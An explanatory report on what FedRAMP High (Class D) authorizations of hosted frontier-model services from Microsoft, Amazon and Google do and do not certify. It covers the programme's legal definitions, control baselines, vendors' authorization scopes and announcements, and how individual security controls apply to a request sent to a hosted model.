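# What FedRAMP High Authorizations of Hosted Frontier Models Certify

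## What a FedRAMP authorization is and who decides what

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the US government's programme for checking the security of commercial cloud services that federal agencies want to use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, established it in December 2011 so that agencies would not each have to examine the same service from scratch. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022 and placed it in the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and manages services for the rest of the government. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information.

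Several FedRAMP-authorized services offer frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. These models are hosted, meaning they run on a cloud provider's servers and agencies send them requests over a network. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, models on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini products all hold FedRAMP's highest authorization level, called High until 2026 and Class D since. How much an agency can infer about a model from that level depends on what FedRAMP assesses and which decisions it leaves to others.

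### A certification and an acceptance of risk

A "FedRAMP authorization" is one of two federal decisions with nearly the same name. Congress defined it in the U.S. Code's *§ 3607. Definitions* as a certification that a cloud product or service has "completed a FedRAMP authorization process" or has received a FedRAMP provisional authorization to operate. The GSA Administrator determines whether a service has completed the process, and has delegated that power to the Director of FedRAMP. The FedRAMP Board, a group of federal technology leaders whom OMB appoints, determines whether a service has a provisional authorization. The definition is procedural and sets no standard of safety or quality, so any substantive standard has to come from the requirements of the process.

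The other decision is an agency's authorization to operate (ATO). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical security standards, gives OMB's definition in its glossary entry *security authorization to operate*. Under that definition, a senior federal official decides to let an information system run and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country. A FedRAMP authorization includes no such acceptance of risk on behalf of the agencies that later use the service.

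FedRAMP writes in *What's Changing in 2026* that "far too many people both inside and outside government" took an authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole federal government, which it is not. The confusion has lasted for years, and FedRAMP now blames its own vocabulary. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, wrote in the memorandum that set the programme's current policy, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), that an authorization is not an endorsement of a product. Under the memorandum, agency officials decide what risk is acceptable for their agency, and the FedRAMP Director decides what risk is acceptable for something that bears FedRAMP's name.

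### From application to use

The company that offers the cloud service applies for the authorization, so if one company trained a model and another hosts it, the host applies. Under the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, the provider must apply in its own name. FedRAMP used to accept applications from the firms that do the testing, but found that this left people unsure who was responsible for the contents. The provider submits a package built around a Security Decision Record, which is a running account of how it meets each requirement and what risk remains for the customer. The provider must have checked the package against the live service within the seven days before submitting it.

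An independent assessor tests the controls, which are the individual security requirements that the service has to meet. The assessor is a private firm accredited by FedRAMP and hired by the provider. The U.S. Code's *§ 3611. Independent assessment* allows FedRAMP to use such firms to analyse and validate providers' security material and to attest to its quality. For a Class D application, the assessment must be less than three months old, though a provider can update one that is up to nine months old by having an assessor review whatever has changed since. Until this year, these firms were usually called "third-party assessment organizations", or 3PAOs. FedRAMP (2026) dropped the term in its new definitions, partly because it covered both the assessments these firms sell to some customers and the advice they sell to others. Because the provider pays its own assessor and wants a good result,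 there is a potential conflict of interest. The safeguards against it include accreditation and FedRAMP's own review of the material as the "final assessor".

FedRAMP then issues the authorization. On the agency path, one agency acts as sponsor. It reviews the provider's security material, signs an ATO for its own use and sends the letter to FedRAMP, which reviews the case and decides whether the service can carry a FedRAMP authorization. The sponsor therefore accepts the risk before FedRAMP decides, and FedRAMP's decision draws on that acceptance, which may well be part of why outsiders confuse the two decisions. On the program path there is no sponsor, and the FedRAMP Director signs alone. FedRAMP now describes the agency path as legacy.

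Every later agency still has to make its own decision. It looks up the authorization, uses the existing assessment as far as practicable, issues its own ATO and sends a copy of the letter to GSA. The presumption of adequacy reduces this work. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3613. Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, agencies must presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for use in their own authorization. Young explained that the presumption holds at or below the level of the authorization, for as long as the provider maintains the authorization. An agency remains responsible for complying with federal information security law, and it can ask for more if it shows a "demonstrable need". The presumption applies to the assessment of security controls, and FedRAMP has not assessed whether the service suits the agency's purpose.

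Three bodies write the rules for these decisions. OMB sets the programme's scope, NIST maintains the catalogue of controls, and the FedRAMP Board sets requirements for authorizations. Young did not expect the Board to take part in approving individual packages.

### What "High" measures

The word "High" comes from a scale of harm. Ross and Swanson (2004), in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, set out for NIST how agencies should sort their systems by the damage that a compromise could do. Officials usually refer to the standard by its number, FIPS 199. An agency considers three kinds of loss separately:

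- confidentiality, when someone sees information who should not;
- integrity, when someone alters or destroys it without authority;
- availability, when people who need the information or the system cannot get at it.

It picks a level for each. Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003) describes a low impact as a limited effect on the agency's mission, its finances or individuals, a moderate impact as a serious effect, and a high impact as a potentially severe or catastrophic one. The highest rating sets the category of the whole system. For example, a service that publishes flood warnings might hold nothing secret and still rank as High, because an outage during a flood could lead to deaths.

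The level therefore describes how much harm a security failure could cause. It does not grade the product, though it is easy to misread that way, particularly when people disagree about a model's quality. A model can give a wrong answer while every server and account works as intended. In that case no data has leaked, nobody has tampered with the model, and it has not gone down, so it is hard to see where on this scale an agency would count the harm from the answer.

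The level determines the baseline, the set of controls that a service has to address. NIST publishes a large catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, and suggests selections from it for low, moderate and high systems. FedRAMP adapts those selections to cloud services. In May 2023 the Joint Authorization Board, which then governed the programme, approved baselines matching the catalogue's fifth revision, as FedRAMP announced in *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released!* (2023). Practitioners call these baselines, and the authorizations built on them, "Rev5".

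The High baseline has 410 controls, according to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. Secondary sources often give 421, the total for the previous revision. FedRAMP removed 60 of the old High controls and added 49, according to the compliance firm RISCPoint (2023). The figure of 410 counts a control and each of its enhancements separately, so managing user accounts is one item and disabling unused accounts is another. The list for Class D in the 2026 rules has 409. It omits the control on "plans of action and milestones", documents in which providers promised to fix known weaknesses by a certain date. FedRAMP abolished these plans on the grounds that providers mostly used them to put off fixing weaknesses.

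These controls fall into eighteen families, including access control, audit logs, physical protection, staff screening, incident response and supply chain. The High baseline has 87 more controls than the Moderate one. The additions include preventing data exfiltration at the network boundary, isolating security functions from the rest of the system, requiring digitally signed software components and screening developers.

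Two services with the same baseline may not be equally strict. Many controls leave a number or frequency blank, such as how often a provider must do a certain check. FedRAMP used to fill in most of these blanks itself. It stopped in June 2026, as it announced in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), and providers now choose and document their own values. FedRAMP argued that the minimum had become a ceiling, because almost every provider given a limit of 30 days promised exactly 30 days, even when its commercial service did the job daily. That may be right, and the change may improve security, but an agency now has to read the provider's record to learn what a control requires in a particular service.

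### The new names and the transition

FedRAMP changed its terms in the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook that it published in late June. "FedRAMP authorization" became "FedRAMP Certification", to keep it apart from an agency's ATO. The statute still has the old word, and a certified service meets the legal requirement to be FedRAMP authorized, so nothing about its legal standing changed. The impact levels gave way to classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, matches the old labels to the new:

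| Level until 2026 | Class since 2026 | Harm that a compromise could do, on the old scale | Controls in the Rev5 baseline of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A (new, for providers on the way to a higher class) | none stated | none |
| Low | B | limited | 156 |
| Moderate | C | serious | 323 |
| High | D | severe or catastrophic | 410 |

Under federal rules, an agency must determine the impact level of its own information system, and a cloud service is one outside resource within that system. FedRAMP made the second change because labelling the service itself "High" made it look as though the agency's work was already done. FedRAMP defines a class as a category of assurance that the provider supplies, from minimal at A to significant at D. The rulebook also sorts changes to a certified service by how much risk they bring, which is important when a provider adds a new model.

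FedRAMP is also replacing its Rev5 process, which relies mainly on documented plans, with FedRAMP 20x, which relies mainly on measured outcomes and repeated automated checks. The rules took effect on 4 July 2026 and become mandatory on 1 January 2027, although a service that already holds a certification has until its first independent assessment after that date to adopt many of them. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027. Existing ones stay active until at least 31 December 2028, unless someone with authority over the programme directs otherwise. A notice from earlier in June had put the likely end no later than 2029 and noted that OMB could set a date at any time.

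The new process is not ready for the highest level, Class D. FedRAMP's launch announcement, *Propelling Change* (2026), listed August opening dates for 20x applications in Classes A, B and C, but only a pilot for Class D. It also opened a temporary Rev5 route that lets some Class B and C providers apply without a sponsor. On that schedule, a provider seeking Class D for a new service seems to need an agency sponsor and the old process. The FedRAMP sections of the U.S. Code expire on 23 December 2027, five years after they passed. Unless Congress renews them, existing Rev5 certifications will remain in place after the law no longer contains the definition of a FedRAMP authorization or the presumption of adequacy that makes one useful.

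### The parts of a hosted model service

A hosted model is a service with several parts, and different people control them. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference servers are the machines that load the weights and compute each response. Content filters are separate classifiers that check prompts and outputs for prohibited material. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the builder of an application puts ahead of whatever the user types. The customer application is the software that staff use, such as a chat window or a tool for searching case files, and an agency or its contractor often builds it.

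FedRAMP certifies what it calls a "cloud service offering." "Federal customer data" is whatever an agency or its users supply to the service, including prompts and any documents pasted into them, but not the provider's own telemetry and usage records. A "third-party information resource" is anything not entirely within the scope of the assessment. An application that the agency builds on top of the model belongs to the agency's own information system and needs its own impact level and ATO. FedRAMP's assessment covers the weights, servers and filters only where they fall within the authorization boundary, which is the line around the systems and data flows being assessed.

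## What has been authorized at Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each define the authorization boundary differently. Microsoft's authorizations cover a service for accessing OpenAI's models, and Google's cover products built on its Gemini models. Amazon's authorization covers a service too, but its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also publishes approvals for individual models within that service. "FedRAMP High authorized" can therefore refer to a particular model, a chat application, or a platform whose models change every few months.

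### Microsoft

Through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and sells access to them. Microsoft added the service to the authorizations its Azure cloud already held instead of seeking a separate one. The two main versions of Azure are commercial Azure, which is open to any customer, and Azure Government, a separate cloud for US government bodies and contractors whose eligibility Microsoft has checked. Microsoft suggests that customers who want its newest AI products consider the commercial version, because Azure Government's extra authorizations can limit what it offers.

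Azure OpenAI was authorized first in Microsoft's commercial cloud. On 1 August 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that the Joint Authorization Board had approved the service within the existing High authorization for commercial Azure. Microsoft listed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the image generator DALL-E as examples of models that agencies could build into their own applications.

Azure Government followed a year later. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (2024), dated 12 August, states that the authorization included GPT-4o, then a new model. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the same approval to September 2024. The later date may come from the Defense Department's approval, which Microsoft added to the original post on 3 September. The Defense Department rates cloud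 services on its own scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

Microsoft's compliance pages are less specific than its announcements. Its list of authorized services, updated in October 2025, includes "Azure OpenAI" once for commercial Azure and once for Azure Government, without naming any models. Microsoft keeps the detailed compliance documents on a private website, where customers can request access.

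Microsoft lists the models that customers can call in a separate catalogue. The April 2026 version listed GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and GPT-4o for Azure Government, with the regions for each but no authorization status. Microsoft had scheduled the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o for retirement from Azure Government on 31 March 2026, and the catalogue offered a November 2024 version under the same name. Microsoft seems to treat the model as a replaceable part of an authorized service. If the authorization applied to a fixed model, Microsoft would probably publish the status of each version.

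### Amazon

Amazon Bedrock offers models from several developers through one interface. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024) announced the service's authorization on 1 August 2024 for the western region of GovCloud, AWS's isolated cloud for government and regulated customers. The announcement named no models.

Nearly ten months later, AWS began to announce approvals for individual models. The first, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. At the same time, AWS announced approval for the Bedrock features Agents, Guardrails, Knowledge Bases and Model Evaluation. Amazon's authorization of the service evidently did not cover everything that customers could reach through it.

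AWS publishes the results in a status table, *Amazon Bedrock models*, with one column for its ordinary US regions and another for GovCloud. The May 2026 version listed 41 models from seven developers, including nine versions of Claude. Many of the 41 were approved in only one of the two environments. Agencies can look up the exact model and environment they plan to use, which makes the table more useful to them than Microsoft's single line.

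On 25 June 2026, AWS announced another group of models in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). In its newsletter for the second half of that month, AWS (2026) listed the seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two sizes of its open-weight GPT-OSS, and four of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Agencies can therefore reach OpenAI's models through two competing hosts, each with its own authorization.

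AWS currently lists Bedrock as certified at Class D (formerly High) in GovCloud, but only at Class C (formerly Moderate) in its ordinary US regions. An agency that needs Class D but sends its prompts to an ordinary region is therefore using a service certified below the level it needs, even if the model is identical.

Bedrock's "serverless" models run on AWS's own machines, and the customer only sends requests. In a footnote to the same list, AWS writes that the certification for these models includes secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring capabilities. All five concern the system that carries and processes a request. In a list like this, "monitoring" probably means security monitoring, though it could also include watching for misuse of the model.

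### Google

Google's first two announcements came within three days of each other in March 2025. One of them, *Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app are first to achieve FedRAMP High authorization* (Rison and Hin, 2025), covered the Gemini chat app and the Gemini features in Gmail, Docs, Drive, Meet, Sheets and Slides. Rison and Hin stressed that Google has no separate government version of Workspace, its office suite. Agencies use the same infrastructure as commercial customers and get new features at the same pace, so they may see changes sooner than agencies that wait for updates to reach a government region.

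*Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High authorization* (Gupta and Rison, 2025) announced the second pair. Vertex AI was Google's platform for developers, and "Generative AI on Vertex AI" hosted the Gemini models. Vertex AI Search let agencies add AI-based search to their websites and records. Neither announcement named a version of Gemini. The platform also carries other companies' models. In June 2025, Anthropic listed Vertex AI as a place where agencies could use Claude at FedRAMP High.

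Gemini for Government, a later offering, bundles several Google AI products for agencies. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* describes two authorizations for it. One is at High under the older Rev5 process, as part of the overall Google Cloud boundary. The other is at Class B, formerly called Low, under the new 20x process. Coalfire Systems is the independent assessor for both Google Cloud and Workspace.

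The two authorizations cover different features. The main component is Gemini Enterprise, a product for searching an organization's data and running AI agents on it. Google Cloud lists Gemini Enterprise in the High scope as "excluding NotebookLM Enterprise", a tool that answers questions about documents a user supplies. It includes NotebookLM Enterprise and the programming assistant Gemini Code Assist in the Class B scope, and notes that this level is for unclassified information of minimal sensitivity. An agency official who reads "Gemini for Government is authorized at High" could easily assume that NotebookLM is included.

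Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists further unauthorized features that customers need to remove or turn off. These include some agents, analytics, data connectors and user-interface features. For at least one agent, the customer has to ask Google to remove it. Other connectors, which let Gemini draw on data in other systems, are within the High authorization, including third-party ones that Google still offers only as a public preview.

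The customer's settings also matter. Google Cloud requires customers who want to meet High obligations to use its "Data Boundary for FedRAMP High", a set of restrictions on where and how their projects run. For Gemini for Government, customers must also choose a US location and configure their network and user permissions. An agency could therefore buy an authorized product and still run it in a way the authorization does not cover.

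### The authorizations side by side

The table gives the dates of the companies' announcements, except in the last two rows, which give the status shown on their 2026 compliance pages.

| Date | Company | Authorized unit | Models named | Environment | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Microsoft | Azure OpenAI, as a service within Azure | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DALL-E, as examples | commercial Azure | High |
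| 1 August 2024 | Amazon | Bedrock, as a service | none | GovCloud (US-West) | High |
| 12 August 2024 | Microsoft | Azure OpenAI, as a service within Azure Government | GPT-4o | Azure Government | High |
| 18 March 2025 | Google | Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace apps | Gemini, no version | Workspace, shared with commercial customers | High |
| 20 March 2025 | Google | Generative AI on Vertex AI, and Vertex AI Search | Gemini, no version | Google Cloud | High |
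| 23 May 2025 | Amazon | four models and four Bedrock features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and 70B | GovCloud | High |
| 25 June 2026 | Amazon | seven models | GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Nemotron Nano 9B v2, Nano 12B v2, Nano 30B and Super 120B | GovCloud | High |
| 2026 list | Amazon | Bedrock, as a service | in a separate status table | ordinary US regions; GovCloud | Class C; Class D |
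| 2026 list | Google | Gemini for Government | Gemini, no version | Google Cloud | High, with exclusions; 20x Class B |

### Availability before approval

A model can be available in a government region before it has FedRAMP approval. The clearest cases are at Amazon. GPT-OSS and Nemotron became available in GovCloud on 29 April 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), about eight weeks before AWS announced their approval. GPT-5.4 followed on 3 June, with a gap of 22 days. AWS (2026) described it at the time as backed by the "compliance scope of AWS GovCloud (US)". The phrase refers to the region, but a reader could think the model already had approval.

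Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be another case. In the June newsletter, AWS reported FedRAMP High approval for the seven OpenAI and Nvidia models, but separately described Opus 4.8 as "now available" in GovCloud. Both statements are in the same paragraph, so the difference in wording is probably deliberate. AWS may have obtained approval for Opus 4.8 since then, which its status table should show.

Announcements of newer models use the same wording. In July, AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026) reported that agencies could use Sonnet 5 in GovCloud, and on 28 August AWS (2026) announced that GovCloud supported SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6. Both announcements concern availability, and neither is good evidence of approval.

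As a general rule, AWS considers all generally available features of a certified service to be in scope unless it excludes them, and has them tested at the next assessment. AWS does not seem to apply this rule to new Bedrock models, which would otherwise be in scope from their first day, before anyone had tested them. Its GovCloud documentation directs readers to one page for available models and to another for the models' Class D certification. There would be little reason to keep two lists if every available model counted as certified.

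Microsoft has had such gaps too, at least for the service as a whole. When it opened Azure OpenAI to Azure Government customers, it was still submitting the service for FedRAMP High, according to *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government*. Gaps for individual models are harder to establish. On 9 September 2026, Microsoft announced in *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) that three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, were available in Azure Government, but it did not claim a FedRAMP authorization for them. They may well fall under the existing authorization for Azure OpenAI, but the public list has only one line for the whole service, so it doesn't show whether they do.

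The same September announcement covered Foundry Agent Service, which lets agencies build AI agents that use tools and carry out several steps. A mirrored copy of Microsoft's product roadmap, apparently from April, lists the service as only "Forecasted" for FedRAMP High, while "Foundry Models", the category that includes OpenAI's models, was already authorized. If the copy is accurate, agencies should not assume that an agent has the same status as the model it uses while the service is still only forecasted.

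An agency may still be able to use a model that lacks approval. AWS tells customers that they may use services outside the scope of its latest assessment, depending on their data and what they are building. But if the FedRAMP package does not cover the model's deployment, the agency cannot rely on the presumption of adequacy and presumably has to assess the deployment itself.

### The wording of the announcements

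The companies' announcements are mostly accurate about security, but many would give a casual reader too broad an impression. For example, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) described FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 as the "highest levels of cloud security certification" for unclassified and controlled unclassified information, which properly limits the claim to cloud security. But the headline announced approval for "Claude", and the approval covered only two models. It did not cover Anthropic's newest models, since the announcement mentioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models only as possible later additions.

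Microsoft had used similar language in 2023, when it called FedRAMP High the "highest level of compliance" with the government's security standards for cloud providers. That phrase is also defensible, but "highest" makes it easier to mistake the level for a grade. Microsoft's later claim that Azure OpenAI was authorized "for all U.S. Government data classification levels" is clearer because it refers to the data that agencies may put into the service.

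In its June 2026 announcement, AWS told agencies that they could build applications on the newly approved models "with confidence that they meet the security and compliance standards" for government work. The second "they" could mean the models or the applications. If it means the applications, AWS promised too much, because those need their own ATOs. In a 2026 blog post on its choice of models, AWS used the slogan "Compliance inherited, not rebuilt". It said more carefully in the same post that customers do not have to start their compliance package from scratch, and it referred them elsewhere for which models are authorized.

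Claims to be first need similar care. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* called the company the first cloud provider to achieve both FedRAMP High and the Defense Department levels for Claude and Llama. FedScoop's news report on the announcement, *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data*, called AWS the first provider to receive "that level of authorization" for the two model families. The claim seems to depend on the combination of levels, since Anthropic wrote, when announcing the same approvals, that agencies could also use Claude through Google at FedRAMP High and Impact Level 2.

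Of the three companies' announcements, Google's mixed security with other qualities the most. After announcing the authorization, Rison and Hin mentioned ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, which they said certifies that Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". Gupta and Rison wrote that features of Vertex AI ground its answers in evidence, reduce hallucinations and ensure "fact checking". Neither claim is about FedRAMP or was attributed to it. But both appear in posts with headlines about a FedRAMP authorization, and an official skimming one could easily conclude that the government had checked whether Gemini's answers are accurate. Google's scope lists contain products, features and levels, with nothing about the accuracy of answers.

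### FedRAMP's priorities for AI services

FedRAMP has also singled out some AI services for faster treatment. On 12 August 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, wrote to the FedRAMP Board to ask for this, according to GSA (2025). The request concerned conversational AI services for routine and repeated use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) put its criteria into effect six days later. To qualify, a service has to meet all five:

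- It offers features that large organizations need: single sign-on, automated management of user accounts, access according to a user's role, and real-time analytics.
- It guarantees that customers' data stays separate and protected. If training on a customer's data produces any model information, that information must not leave the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five major agencies want it, or the Council specifically recommends it.
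- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing government-wide contract.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance for priority.

None of these criteria concerns how the model behaves. A service could meet all of them with a model that often gives wrong answers or follows instructions hidden in a document, provided that agencies still wanted it. The criteria only decide which services get priority and extra support from FedRAMP, and each provider still has to pass a security assessment. The criteria do suggest that in 2025 FedRAMP and the agencies were short of chat tools that staff could log into and buy through normal channels.

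The first service on the priority list was ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI offers directly to organizations. OpenAI planned to complete a 20x authorization at the Low level by early November 2025. By then, Microsoft had held High authorization for more than two years for a service running OpenAI's models, so the authorization level an agency gets for OpenAI's technology depends on which company's service it buys.

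## How the security controls act on a request to a hosted model

Suppose an analyst at a federal law-enforcement agency uses a case-search tool that the agency built to summarize a witness statement. The tool sends the statement to an approved Claude model on Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud and displays the resulting summary. Dozens of controls in the Class D baseline apply to this request, and AWS has published enough about Bedrock's design to show what many of them do.

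AWS and the agency divide the security work under what AWS calls the shared responsibility model. According to *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock manual, AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, while customers look after their own content and configure the services they use. FedRAMP's assessment covers AWS's share. The agency's share is part of its own ATO, so the agency can make serious mistakes without affecting AWS's certification.

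FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires the provider to show the assessor, for each control, that a measure is in place and that it works. For a firewall, the provider would show the rules that block traffic and figures on the traffic they have blocked. The assessor must examine the firewall itself at a technical level, since documents and screenshots are not enough. FedRAMP's rules do not list the evidence for each control, so assessors have some freedom in what they examine.

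### Sign-in and permission

The analyst signs in to the agency's tool, which calls Bedrock with its own AWS credentials. IA-02, the control on identifying users, therefore applies twice, to the tool under the agency's ATO and to AWS's systems under FedRAMP. It requires a provider to identify each user individually and tie that identity to any software acting for the user. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* adds that multi-factor authentication must be phishing-resistant, so that a fake login page cannot capture anything an attacker could reuse. Enhancements of IA-02 require one factor to come from a separate device and the service to accept the smart cards that federal employees carry. An assessor would probably inspect the login settings and watch a sign-in attempt fail without the second factor.

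AWS recommends, but does not require, that customers use multi-factor authentication on every account. An agency could therefore protect one of its AWS accounts with only a password, and AWS would still pass IA-02.

The request also needs permission. AC-03 requires the system to enforce the applicable access rules, and AC-06 requires those rules to give people and software no more access than they need. The agency writes the rules, and AWS supplies the mechanism that enforces them. According to AWS's *Security*, a page for people who build AI applications, customers can set these permissions in fine detail through "roles", sets of permissions that a person or program can take on. An assessor can test the mechanism by calling a model from an account that lacks permission and checking that the call fails.

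Neither control tests whether the agency's rules are sensible. If the agency lets all its staff use the tool, Bedrock will process their requests and AC-03 will still pass. The agency also has to decide for itself whether the law allows it to send this statement to a model.

### Encryption and the model's server

The statement then travels to Bedrock over a network. SC-08 requires the provider to protect data in transit, and SC-13 governs the cryptography it uses. AWS accepts only connections that use version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. For a federal system, older FedRAMP guidance also requires that the software or hardware doing the encrypting has passed testing under a NIST standard called FIPS 140. Customers who need this have to connect through network addresses that AWS provides, called FIPS endpoints.

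The same guidance told assessors to validate the encryption of every data flow and data store and to confirm that the provider's diagrams showed it accurately. For the analyst's request, that means tracing the statement from the agency's tool to the inference server and back, and finding each point where it is encrypted or decrypted.

Encryption in transit no longer protects the statement once it reaches the model. The inference server has to work on readable text, so the statement is unencrypted in its memory for at least as long as the request takes. The statement's security then depends on who and what can reach the server. SC-07 requires the provider to monitor and control traffic at the system's edges and at important points inside it. SC-39 requires the provider to keep running programs separate, and SC-04 requires it to prevent leaks through shared resources, such as memory that still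 holds the previous customer's prompt.

Bedrock also separates AWS from the companies that trained the models. In each Bedrock region, AWS keeps one "model deployment account" for each model provider. An AWS account is a container for computing resources with its own permissions. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the model providers cannot enter them. When Anthropic delivers a model, Bedrock puts a full copy of Anthropic's inference and training software in the account and runs it there. AWS says Anthropic has no access to customers' prompts, the model's responses or Bedrock's logs because it cannot enter the account.

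According to AWS, this design lets a law-enforcement agency send a witness statement to Claude without sending it to Anthropic, and the request stays within AWS's network and the customer's chosen region. But Anthropic's software still runs in the same place as the prompts. If that software contained code to send data elsewhere, keeping Anthropic's staff out of the account would not be enough to stop it. The Class D baseline has controls for this case. SC-07(05) requires network traffic to be blocked unless someone has specifically allowed it, and SC-07(10) covers attempts to move data out. An assessor would want to see who has permission to enter a deployment account, which outbound connections the account allows, and what happens when a program inside it tries to make a forbidden one.

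The account keeps the developer away from the customer's data, but it is not a check on the model the developer delivered, and a full copy of that model includes any faults it has.

### Storage and logging

SC-28 requires protection for stored data. In this example, the agency stores the main copies of the text. The statement came from its case database, and the tool saves the summary wherever the agency has chosen. According to AWS's *Data encryption*, Bedrock encrypts data at rest, and customers can manage the keys for their own resources through a separate AWS service. The provider may also keep prompts temporarily to look for misuse.

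Under SA-09(05), FedRAMP requires providers at Class D to process and store federal customer data, and run the services that handle it, in the United States, its territories or another place under US jurisdiction. CM-12 requires the provider to document which components hold the data and which users can access them. An assessor can compare that record with the live system.

Two kinds of log could record the analyst's request. CloudTrail, AWS's general activity log, shows which role called which service, and when. Model invocation logging captures the full text of the request and the response, according to the security company Aqua Security. The customer has to switch it on. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for weak settings, checks whether this logging is on and warns that without it, stolen credentials or attempts to manipulate the model could go unnoticed.

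AU-12, the control on generating audit records, allows this division because it requires the provider to offer the ability to log events and to let designated people choose which ones. AWS can meet that requirement by offering invocation logging, even if an agency never turns it on. If someone acts on the summary and it is found to be wrong six months later, an agency without invocation logs could show that the tool called Claude that afternoon, but might have no record of what Claude wrote.

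The drawback of turning on the logs is that they create another copy of the witness statement. Prowler advises customers to encrypt the logs, restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them. The agency is responsible for all three, and an assessor hired by AWS will not check whether the agency has done them.

### Staff, patches and incidents

Some of the engineers who maintain the servers could reach customers' data while doing so. PS-03 requires the provider to screen its personnel, and PS-07 extends personnel rules to outside firms. FedRAMP does not require all of these people to be US citizens. Its guidance on PS-07 requires the provider to document any nationality rules for each type of account, and to state explicitly if it has none.

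MA-05(01) sets stricter rules for maintenance staff who are not citizens or who lack the right clearances. An escort who is cleared, authorized and "technically qualified" must supervise them. Before the work starts, the provider must wipe the system's temporary memory and remove or disconnect its permanent storage, or use an alternative safeguard if that is impossible. An assessor would look at the list of maintenance staff, the records of their sessions and what the escorts know about the systems.

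An inference server also runs ordinary software, which has security flaws. RA-05 requires the provider to scan for these flaws, and SI-02 requires it to fix them and to test each fix for side effects before installing it. CM-14 requires the provider to verify the digital signature on specified software before installing it, or to use another cryptographic check if no signature is available. An assessor could check these controls by comparing the software versions on a running server with the provider's inventory and recent scans.

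FedRAMP counts a flaw as reachable from the internet if data from the internet could trigger it, even on a machine with no direct connection. That definition suits hosted models, because an inference server inside a closed account may still process a document downloaded from the internet. But the scans check for flawed software and bad configurations, and would not detect a model's tendency to invent details. The baseline also includes input validation and penetration testing, which may or may not cover the wording of a prompt.

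Finally, suppose another customer reads the witness statement. IR-04 requires AWS to detect and contain the incident, remove its cause and recover, and IR-06 requires AWS to report it. AWS must tell FedRAMP about any incident that affects, or probably affects, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. An outage alone does not qualify. In the spring of 2026, FedRAMP proposed reporting deadlines of 15 minutes to one hour for Class D, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. An assessor can check these controls against records of past incidents and practice exercises.

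### A model that summarizes falsely

Suppose Bedrock is running a different model that writes fluent summaries but often gets an important fact wrong. It reports that the witness identified the suspect when the witness failed to identify anyone. AWS might have released this model through its normal process without knowing about the fault, or an intruder might have swapped it in. The analyst sees the same false summary either way, but the two cases affect the controls differently.

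| Control | AWS releases the false model normally | An intruder swaps it in |
|---|---|---|
| IA-02 and AC-03, sign-in and permission | no change | no change for the analyst, though a failure here may explain how the intruder got in |
| SC-08 and SC-28, encryption | no change | no change |
| AU-12, logging | no change; the log accurately records a false summary | no change for the summary; the log may also show the swap |
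| RA-05, scanning for flaws | no change | no change, unless the intruder used a flaw that a scan should have found |
| CM-05, limits on who can change the system | no change | fails, because someone without authority made a change |
| SI-07, integrity checks | no change; the file matches the approved one | should detect the swap, if the checks include the weights |
| IR-04, incident handling | probably no security incident | a security incident |

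Integrity checks look for unauthorized changes, commonly by comparing a file's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, with the hash of the approved version. This works well on model weights, but if the approved model itself summarizes falsely, its hash will still match and the check won't detect the problem. AU-10, which requires proof of who sent or changed data, would help the agency prove that the false summary came from Bedrock, but wouldn't help it detect the error.

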